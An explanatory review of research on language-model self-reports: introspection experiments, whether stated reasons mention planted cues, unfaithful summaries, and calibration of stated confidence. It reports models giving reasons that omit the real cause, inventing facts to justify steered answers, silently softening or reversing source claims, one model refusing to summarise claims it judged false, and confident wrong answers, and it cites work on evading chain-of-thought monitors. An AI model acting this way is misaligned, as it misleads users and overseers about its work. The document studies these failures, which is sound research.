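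That later training also seems to hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in the hidden states that makes the model refuse requests, the model detected 63.8 percent of injections instead of 10.8 percent, though its false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. A model's denial that it can observe anything about itself may therefore be partly a trained habit, and is weak evidence that it has no access to its own processing.

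*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that even noticing an injection may be weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. The researchers added trials in which they left the hidden states alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the original test, often classed these prompts as injections. When the researchers added a third answer option for changes to the prompt, Llama scored close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may be reacting to anything unusual, whether it is in the prompt or in their hidden states.

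Singh and colleagues accept that the signal on injection trials must come from inside the model, since the prompt contains nothing odd. Their objection concerns Lindsey's fourth condition. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in the hidden states grew too large would pass the test, and few people would call that self-knowledge. Whatever the ability is called, it is of little use to Anna, because a signal that something is unusual would not help a model explain how it wrote an ordinary letter, when nothing unusual happened.

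### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey's inserted-word test is closer to writing, and it resembles the test of whether a model's report follows a planted "green" or the written "rabbit". Lindsey gave Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually said it was an accident.

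The model could have reached this verdict just by seeing that "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. To test this, Lindsey ran the conversation again and added the concept of bread to the hidden states for the sentence, before the inserted answer. The text was the same, but the model now accepted the word as its own more often. Adding a random other word had less effect, and adding "bread" after the inserted answer did not have a similar effect. The model's verdict therefore depended partly on what its hidden states had contained before the word appeared, which no reader of the conversation could see.

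*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) extended this from single words to the topic of a reply. Chat models given an open-ended prompt had largely settled on a topic before the first token, and they became less certain about each next word if the experimenters began the reply with a different topic. This fits the evidence that models prepare some features of a reply in advance, though a topic is far from a full plan. When asked, the models could also say that someone else had written the start of the reply. They did this through a different mechanism from the one that made them less certain, and it operated only just before they answered. A model thus seems to check whether it meant the words when a question requires it, rather than keep a running record of which words it meant.

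So when a model writes "I chose this word because...", the claim that it chose the word can have some basis in its earlier hidden states, but the reason it gives has no such support. When the planted concept led Opus 4.1 to accept "bread" as its own, the model also made up a story about why bread had come to mind, then withdrew it as too strange. In another example, the story was more plausible and the model stated it with confidence. The real cause was Lindsey's intervention, which the model did not mention.

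If someone had secretly changed "plumber" to "rowboat" in Anna's letter, the model could probably tell her that it had not meant to write "rowboat". It might do so partly by consulting its earlier states, although it could also tell from the absurdity of the word alone. If she asked why it had written "plumber" rather than "someone", these experiments give her no reason to trust the answer. The experiments also used isolated words and artificial changes to the hidden states, and Lindsey describes the abilities they revealed as highly unreliable.

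### Reporting learned preferences

The best results so far come from asking models how they weigh things when they make a choice. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that no amount of common sense could reveal. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with its own type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and 100. Macbeth always took the option with the higher score:

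score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is the option's value on one attribute, adjusted to a common scale. The models trained on 50 choices for each decision-maker but never saw the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then worked out from new choices which weights the models were using. They asked the models in separate conversations how heavily the models were weighting each attribute, so the models could not look back at their choices and infer the weights from them. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and those they used.

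| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained model reporting its learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Natural preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Natural preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

"Practice" here means training on examples of correct reports. For the learned weights, the researchers trained the models on half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. For the natural preferences, they trained the models on all 100 and tested them on 100 new ones. The final row is encouraging because practice on only the artificial preferences also improved reports about choices the models already knew how to make. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation measured in people is about 0.80. However, some of the models'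 accuracy on natural preferences may come from common sense. If a model prefers quiet apartments because most people do, it can also report that preference by knowing what most people like.

It is still unclear whether the models introspect. Training on choices may have taught them both to favor low ceilings and, as a side effect, to say that they do. Their reports would then be accurate even though the models hadn't consulted whatever drives their choices. Settling this requires examining the models' internal processing.

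### What accurate reporters have in common

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models and tracked them during training. They used "faithfulness" for the correlation between the weights a model reports and the weights it uses. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of the version with 32 billion parameters already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. By 3,000 steps, the correlation for choices had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although the training had never included a report. Smaller versions learned to choose about as well, but none developed accurate reports in the main experiment. The versions with four and eight billion parameters tended to report the opposite of their preferences, which the researchers can't explain.

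Two models can thus make nearly the same choices while only one of them describes those choices correctly. To find out why, Atkinson and colleagues removed what the models had learned, layer by layer. In the model that described its choices correctly, the information about preferences appeared five or six layers earlier than in the other. They suspect that the mechanisms for putting a preference into words can use this information only if it is available early enough. A further experiment supports this: Qwen3-14B reported its preferences poorly after training in all 40 of its layers, but much better when only the first 10, 15 or 20 were trained.

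They also looked for a sign of accurate reporting that doesn't require reading the reports. For each of 32 invented characters, they trained one faithful and one unfaithful model, both of which chose well. They estimated how much each newly trained part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns with a score that is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The faithful models averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08. The two patterns were more alike in the faithful models, as one would expect if the reports drew on whatever drove the choices.

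The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't certify an individual model as faithful. Some faithful models scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be right for the wrong reasons. The preferences were also very simple, with five numbers each. Still, the result gives a clearer idea of the connection a trustworthy account would need to the processing it describes. Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 seems to have lacked that connection.

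### Habits and events

When a model reports how much weight it gives a factor, it is describing a habit. GPT-4o could say how much Macbeth cares about ceilings without having chosen a condo in that conversation, and its answer would also apply to later choices. "I usually turn requests into questions" is the same type of claim, and a model might get it right, especially if it has been trained to report accurately. Without such training, the results in *Strangers to Themselves* suggest that it would mostly describe what AI assistants usually do. That description may be accurate enough for a polite letter, since assistants have much in common.

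An account of writing a page mainly describes events. The writer considers an opening, rejects it, notices that a line sounds harsh and changes it for a particular reader. To report this accurately, a model would need access to a sequence of states over hundreds of tokens, to the alternatives it nearly chose, and to what decided between them. The abilities shown in these experiments are much more limited. Models can sometimes tell what single word they were about to produce, whether a word matches what they were going to say, or that something has disturbed their hidden states. When asked to name the main character of a story before writing it, they did no better than the simplest guessing strategy, even after training.

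Some of these results will become outdated. *Looking Inward* tested models from 2024, and the inserted-word test worked best in the most capable models available to Lindsey at the time. Newer models may be able to report more, particularly if developers train them to. But general progress alone may not be enough, because Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were not clearly better than much smaller models at predicting what was distinctive about their own behavior.

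If the model says that it usually turns requests into questions, Anna can check this habit by sending her prompt twenty times and counting how often it does so. She can't check "My first draft sounded demanding" this way, because new letters would not show what happened on that one occasion.

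## Do the stated reasons name what drove the output?

Experimenters can rarely trace what caused an output, so many of them plant a cause in the prompt and check whether the model's stated reasons mention it.

### Planting a cue

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question, then switches to C when an experimenter asks again and adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. The professor's opinion, which researchers call a cue or hint, probably caused the switch. If the model explains its choice purely in terms of chemistry, its reasons may be plausible, but they aren't faithful because they leave out the cause.

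*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the test in 2023. Their cues included patterns in the order of the example answers and opinions attributed to authority figures. The cues swayed models on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test on reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

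Young extended the test to 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Whenever a model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought presented the cue as something the answer depended on. The table covers the five cues that consisted of added text.

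| Cue | Answers it changed | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the prompt labels this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

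The overall rate was 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. The models acknowledged cues that involved breaking rules more often than cues that appealed to consistency or authority. Writing prompts seldom contain rule-breaking cues such as stolen answer keys, but they often contain opinions and earlier drafts, which are closer to appeals to authority and consistency.

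DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that the judge was more lenient. The rate also depends heavily on the counting method. A second method, which accepted certain keywords as proof of acknowledgment, gave a rate of 97.3 percent for the professor's opinion instead of 53.9. A chain of thought can easily include a mention of a professor without any acknowledgment that the answer relied on one.

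Anna would normally read the reply rather than the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only 28.6 percent of the replies did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so there was little reason for the replies to mention the cue. The gap shows that a reply can leave out what the chain of thought contains, but not that a model would still leave out the cue if the user asked for reasons.

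### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a missing cue may show only that an explanation is incomplete, since a few sentences can't describe everything that happened inside a model. They ran the usual test on three small models, and at least 80 percent of the chains of thought failed it. They then trained the models to unlearn single steps of the reasoning that had failed. In some models, this changed the answer in more than half of the cases they could test, so the written steps did reflect something the answer depended on. They also found that a cue can affect the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to list only the facts that favor C.

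Next, they sampled up to 128 replies per question to see whether a model that omitted the cue once would mention it on another try. If n replies followed the cue and c of them mentioned it, the chance of finding at least one mention among k replies is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. For the professor's opinion, this chance came close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 replies, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. Extra replies hardly helped when the cue was a tag or a row of black squares marking the answer.

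The 0.9 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that mentioned the cue in only one reply out of eight would score about 0.88, and Anna gets only one reply. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the stated reasons had no effect. But someone who wants to know why the model chose C still doesn't know that it would have chosen B without the professor.

### Reasons for an answer already reached

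*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which found that deleting the reasoning seldom changes the answer, also looked for the answer in the hidden states before the reasoning began. Five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered yes-or-no questions. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before the chain of thought and calculated a direction, w:

w = average state before a "yes" answer − average state before a "no" answer.

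To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely its hidden state pointed along w. They scored the predictions by the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. These are the averages over the five models:

| Task | Accuracy gained from reasoning | Score of the prediction before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
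| Is this behavior socially acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

On questions about behavior and anachronisms, the reasoning barely improved accuracy, and the probe predicted the conclusion almost perfectly before the model wrote anything. Its predictions were much less accurate on logic questions, presumably because the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

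The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the hidden states during the reply. This often reversed a correct answer, and did so more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. Sometimes the model gave true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In other cases it made up a fact to fit the new answer. For example, a model steered to call a sports sentence plausible wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". The steering caused this false answer, but the model cited only Messi's supposed career as its reason.

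This shows that a model can write reasons for a conclusion that someone imposed on it, but not how often it does something similar without interference. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly. The steering rarely worked on the one reasoning model in the study.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) planted cues and probed the hidden states of three models with four to eight billion parameters. They kept only chains of thought that didn't mention the cue. Before the model had written anything, a probe could predict whether the cue would change its answer. It did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did at detecting the cue's influence after reading the entire chain of thought. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better. A stronger reader might have noticed more,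 but the hidden states contained information about the cue's influence that the reasoning did not make obvious.

Cues changed more answers on everyday common-sense questions than on algebra problems. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that cues have more effect when a question is loosely constrained. If so, cues should affect writing especially strongly, because a letter, for example, can begin in many acceptable ways.

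### Asking for the smallest change

Anna could ask for something more precise than a reason: "What is the smallest change to my prompt that would have made you open with something other than the fault?" The answer would be a prediction she could test by making the change and sending the prompt again.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on simple decisions. Given two to four facts, each model judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, a house cost more than $1.5 million or a patient had heart disease. The researchers had each model judge every possible combination of the facts, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly which changes would reverse its decision. They then asked the model to change the facts of each case so that it would have decided the other way.

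When the prompt didn't ask for a small change, the models nearly always proposed a change that reversed their decision, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46 percent of cases. That answer reveals almost nothing about how the model values houses.

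When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, most models changed too little. In the income task, the share of changes that reversed the decision fell from 97.1 to 36.3 percent. Across all models and tasks, an average of 14.9 percent of answers identified the smallest change that worked, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task.

The reasoning models were almost perfect at working out which of several cases was closest to the original, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues read 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found that it treated the decision-maker as some other system and never tried to predict its own decision. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. Newer models may do better, but these tasks had at most four facts to vary, while Anna's prompt has dozens of words, any of which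 could matter.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

An explanation that omits a cause might still help a reader predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed each volunteer a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question. For example, if the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the follow-up might be whether it could outrun a sports car. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without seeing its explanation and then with it.

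With the explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Over 700 questions, that is 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. The explanations raised their average confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because a detail in the explanation sounded relevant.

Language models that made the same kind of prediction benefited more from the explanations, which raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. These models could also decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than chains of thought.

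These gains are compatible with the planted-cue results because an explanation can omit the planted cue and still contain information that helps predict answers to similar questions. In one example, GPT-4's explanation included the fact that a US school program gives free or cheaper lunches only to eligible students. A volunteer used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. GPT-4 would probably rely on the same fact in both answers, even if a professor's opinion had influenced the first one.

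The explanation is less useful when the follow-up question changes something the explanation doesn't cover. One volunteer read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", but couldn't tell what GPT-4 would say once the conditions changed. It is even harder to name the smallest change that would flip the decision, because that requires knowing the exact point at which it flips.

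The remark about busy landlords could be useful in the same limited way. Anna could use it to predict that the model's next repair letter will also open with the fault, and that may well be true even if landlords' reading habits did not influence this letter. But she could have predicted the same thing from the letter alone.

### Summaries that silently change the source

All these tests used short answers. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied summaries, calling a summary "faithful" if it reports what its source claims. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, in which each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair were identical except that the claim in the first agreed with what models believe and the claim in the second contradicted it. If a model summarised the first accurately but not the second, the claim must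 have caused the difference. The false claim in the second document therefore works much like a planted cue.

The researchers tested 22 versions of models from eight families. All 22 reported the unwelcome claims less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. A summary with a separate, open disclaimer still counted as faithful. Among the other summaries, some departures from the source were much easier to notice than others. After training on preferred and rejected replies, Tulu 3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without any warning for 46.9 percent of safety-related documents, up from 6.2 percent before that stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap overall but tended to refuse, so the user could at least see that something was missing.

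Zahraei and colleagues also had the models reason before summarising. When GPT-4o departed from the source, it most often reasoned about structure and style without mentioning that the claim was false or that the summary would change it. This is the closest parallel in prose writing to a model leaving a planted cue out of its explanation. Claude usually argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation and then declined to report the claim. Zahraei and colleagues consider this pattern especially dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible while the model abandons the task. But Claude's reasoning explains the cause better than GPT-4o's, since the two documents differed only in whether the claim was true.

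Asking for reasoning did not reliably keep the summaries accurate. For Llama 3.1 70B, it widened the gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Explicitly telling the models to stick to the document helped most of them but made five of the fifteen worse.

The documents were artificial and asserted their claims forcefully. When seven models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, they still departed from the source in 37 to 46 percent of cases when they did not reason first. They usually softened the claim, and only 2 of the 4,592 summaries written with and without reasoning stated the opposite without disclosing the change. Undisclosed reversals may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but a reader who hasn't seen the source could easily miss a softened claim too.

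### Planted cues in stories and letters

The closest thing to a planted-cue test for creative writing asks models to judge stories rather than write them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 pairs of stories and asked which was better and why. After each story they added an invented label, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or a note about the author's education. They then swapped the labels without changing the stories.

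Averaged over labels and models, the swap shifted the choice of story by about 23 percentage points, but the stated reasons mentioned the label only 2 percent of the time. When the models compared factual explanations instead of stories, the labels had less effect (18 points) and the reasons mentioned them more often (10 percent). Labels marking stories as old or new shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, but its reasons never mentioned age. Labels describing the author's education shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points, and its reasons mentioned them 13 percent of the time.

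These percentages aren't directly comparable with Young's, because they include cases where the label changed nothing and the model had no influence to report. The labels for the author's gender had little effect, for example, so leaving them out was reasonable. A mention doesn't prove influence either. On the factual explanations, Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons, although swapping those labels barely affected its choices. But the omissions for age and education are too large to explain this way. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found no mentions at all. GPT-4o chose the first story 78 percent of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model, and 62 percent when the labels were swapped. The format also put the choice before the reason, as in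 Anna's reply.

When a model writes the text itself, a small phrase in the prompt can have a large effect. *Would this change your answer?* describes a method for finding such phrases. A model answers a prompt 30 times, and another model looks for something unexpected in the replies, then edits the prompt to see which change makes it disappear. In one case, a request for a lighthearted comedy produced a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story remained a comedy. Few writers would list the word "hooked" among their reasons. These replies came without a chain of thought, but the researchers also used the method on reasoning models and found causes that the visible reasoning didn't reveal.

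It is hard to find published tests that plant a cue, have a model write an essay, story or piece of feedback, and then check whether its stated reasons mention the cue. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) had language models give feedback on 600 persuasive essays by middle-school students, varying the description of the student while keeping the essay the same. Also asking the models for their reasons would turn this into a planted-cue test.

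A version for Anna's letter could work like this:

1. Add "I work for a law firm" to her prompt and choose a feature it might affect, such as whether the letter mentions the landlord's legal duties.
2. Generate 100 letters with the added sentence and 100 without it, asking for reasons below each letter.
3. Look at the letters that have both the added sentence and the feature, and count how many of the accounts mention Anna's job.

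Suppose 70 letters mention legal duties with the sentence and 10 without it. The sentence would then be responsible for about 60 of the 70, assuming it didn't also stop some letters from mentioning legal duties. Nobody could tell which 60, but faithful accounts of the 70 letters should mention her job in roughly six out of seven cases. If only a few accounts mentioned it and the rest referred to "a firm but polite tone", most would have left out the cause.

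The test would need two safeguards. A sentence that doesn't affect the feature, perhaps "I work for a bakery", would show how often the model mentions Anna's job even when it has no influence. The experimenter should also ask some copies of the model directly why the letter mentions legal duties, because a general account might leave out the job just because there are many other choices to cover, an objection Zaman and Srivastava raise.

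### Reasoning that the task requires

Emmons and colleagues give a good reply to some of these results in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). In many planted-cue tests, the model could have answered without any written reasoning, so the reasoning didn't have to contain the real cause. But if a problem is so hard that a model can solve it only by writing out the steps, later steps depend on earlier ones, and the text has to contain much of the actual work.

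The weak predictions for logic questions support it. Gemma 2 9B answered 65.4 percent of these correctly without reasoning and 89.6 percent with it, so the model needed the written steps to get many of them right. It would be harder to give a false account of those steps, because a false step would tend to make the answer wrong. Even then, the steps may not explain everything. A proof can be correct and complete without showing that the model looked for it only because a professor had suggested the conclusion.

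A few writing tasks require a model to work through steps in its chain of thought. If Anna wanted the letter to state the day a 28-day repair deadline expires, the model might need to count the days there, and she could check the calculation. Most choices in a short letter need no such steps, and Liu and colleagues found that thinking first helps much less with writing than with mathematics.

The remark about busy landlords, which the model wrote after the letter, is much closer to a justification of an easy choice. If the letter had opened with a friendly greeting, the model could have explained just as convincingly that landlords respond better to courtesy.

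## Does the percentage track whether an answer is right?

Anna's model put its confidence in the letter at 90 percent. Such figures are easier to test on questions with known answers, because researchers can mark hundreds of answers right or wrong. They measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of right answers. They also measure discrimination, which is how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones, and which can be good when calibration is poor or poor when calibration is good.

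### Ten answers and three scores

Suppose Anna asks a model ten factual questions about renting and has it state its confidence in each answer. These results are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The model's average confidence is 76 percent and it gets 60 percent of answers right, so it is overconfident by 16 percentage points. Researchers usually report three more scores.

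Expected calibration error, or ECE, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here it is

ECE = (5/10 × 0.10) + (3/10 × 0.03) + (2/10 × 0.50) = 0.16,

and a perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, calculated for each answer separately, where p is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90 percent adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers add up to 2.02, so the Brier score is 0.202. Lower is better, and stating 50 percent for every answer would give 0.25.

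AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs and ties in 6, the AUROC is (16 + 3)/24, or about 0.79.

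Suppose another model answers ten easier questions, gets nine right and gives its confidence as 90 percent every time. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.09, both much better than the first model's. But its AUROC is 0.5, because Anna can't use the figure to tell which of the ten answers is wrong. Any model that always states its overall accuracy gets a perfect ECE, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

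The second model also benefits from the easier questions. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that calibration scores combine how well a model answers with how well it judges its answers. The same model can therefore appear well calibrated on an easy test and badly calibrated on a hard one.

### The confidence table of metacognitive prompting

Wang and Zhao also analysed the percentages that their five-step prompt produced. They called anything above 75 percent high confidence and the rest low, and averaged the results over all their models and tasks.

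| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 55.6% | 32.5% |
| Low confidence | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The four cells are percentages of all answers, so finding the accuracy at each confidence level takes some division. Of the answers given with high confidence, 63 percent were right (55.6 / 88.1). Of those given with low confidence, 43 percent were right (5.1 / 11.9). High-confidence answers were therefore right more often, but more than a third of them were still wrong.

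The model gave high confidence for 83 percent of its wrong answers (32.5 of every 39.3). A reader who checked only the low-confidence answers would have found about one error in six.

Wang and Zhao read the same table more favourably. They conclude that the method typically gives "an accurate reflection of its own performance", citing the 55.6 percent of answers that were both confident and right. But that figure is high mainly because the models were confident 88.1 percent of the time and right 60.7 percent of the time. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, 53.5 percent of answers would still have been both confident and right, only about two points fewer.

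Wang and Zhao also take the small share of unsure and wrong answers (6.8 percent) as a sign of reliable self-assessment. A larger share would be a better sign, since these are the errors that the models flagged. Wang and Zhao do acknowledge that the 32.5 percent is considerable and call for better calibration.

The AUROC calculated from the table, which has only two levels of confidence, is about 0.54. It may have been higher with the original percentages, because the cut at 75 puts an answer at 80 in the same group as one at 99. The averages also combine very different tasks, from recognising paraphrases to labelling European laws.

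### Early findings

The models in that table date from 2023. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) summarises other research from the period, which gave a similar picture. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models could sometimes judge their own answers, using the probability a model gave to the word "True" when asked whether its answer was true. Lin and colleagues showed, also in 2022, that training could teach a model to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that asking a chat model for its confidence could work better than using the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. By 2024, broad comparisons such as that of Xiong and colleagues had found that models were systematically overconfident, that the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal, and that no way of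 asking was always best.

### Where things stand in 2026

Newer models can do much better on simple factual questions. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 a hundred trivia questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. They dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed. On the other 99, DeepSeek had an AUROC of 0.956 and a calibration error of 0.03, while Sonnet had 0.937 and 0.05. These scores are rough because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet eight, but both AUROCs are far higher than the 0.54 above.

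The researchers also checked every answer that the automatic marking had counted as wrong. Four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the marking rejected "Hazell" because the answer key had "James Hazell". When a model gives an answer like this with high confidence, the marking mistake makes the model look overconfident. There were so few real errors that a handful of these mistakes can change the result.

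Harder questions produce a wider spread of scores. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. Some require careful arithmetic or a mental picture of moving objects. Others ask for details such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*, or the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed among the four options and gave its confidence as 25 percent would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 15 models, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being among the newest Google models tested, so a recent model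 is not necessarily well calibrated.

The gap between a single model's confidence and accuracy can be close to zero on one task and very large on another. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, is a good example because several groups have tested it.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and other leading models on two tasks. On a quiz about reading values from charts, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 percent and got 97.1 percent right. The other task, which six models took, had 41 questions about invented financial documents, many of which required combining facts from several files. Over three runs with only the relevant files available, GPT-5.6 Sol stated between 90 and 100 percent confidence in all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98.5 percent, but got 82.9 percent right. Its average confidence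 was nearly the same on both tasks, although its calibration was excellent on the charts and poor on the documents.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models that had to say whether a portrait was real. Most models tested in June were overconfident, one by 29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by 0.1 points.

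The largest gap between stated confidence and results comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear answer, 87 were left. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

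The table gives average stated confidence minus the share right, in percentage points. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, took three of the four tests.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | +0.8 | −7.8 |
| Spotting AI portraits | +0.1 | −5.7 |
| Questions on financial documents | +15.6 | +2.4 |
| Open conjectures (Sol Ultra) | +51.4 | – |

Two of these gaps need some caution. The marking program for the financial documents sometimes rejected correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million", which makes the models look more overconfident than they were. In a harder version of the task with many irrelevant files, 72 percent of the six models' wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional re-marking lowered that to about 50 percent. The model picked the conjectures itself, and the ones it was most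 confident about will tend to include those it overrated, but this can't account for most of a 51-point gap. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible first step as nearly a full proof.

The model's probabilities were still somewhat useful for choosing which conjectures to work on. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, although nine successes, some of them on closely related problems, are too few to estimate it precisely. The model had terrible calibration but fair discrimination, the reverse of the model that always answers 90 percent.

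On the financial documents, the two models also differed in how much their confidence figures helped a reader find mistakes. With only the relevant files available, Fable 5 got 95 percent of answers right when it stated 90 percent confidence or more, and 65 percent right when it stated between 80 and 89, so a reader with limited time should check the answers in the lower range. GPT-5.6 Sol had no comparable group to check. Even with the irrelevant files added, it stated less than 90 percent only five times, and 22 of its 26 errors came with figures of 90 percent or more.

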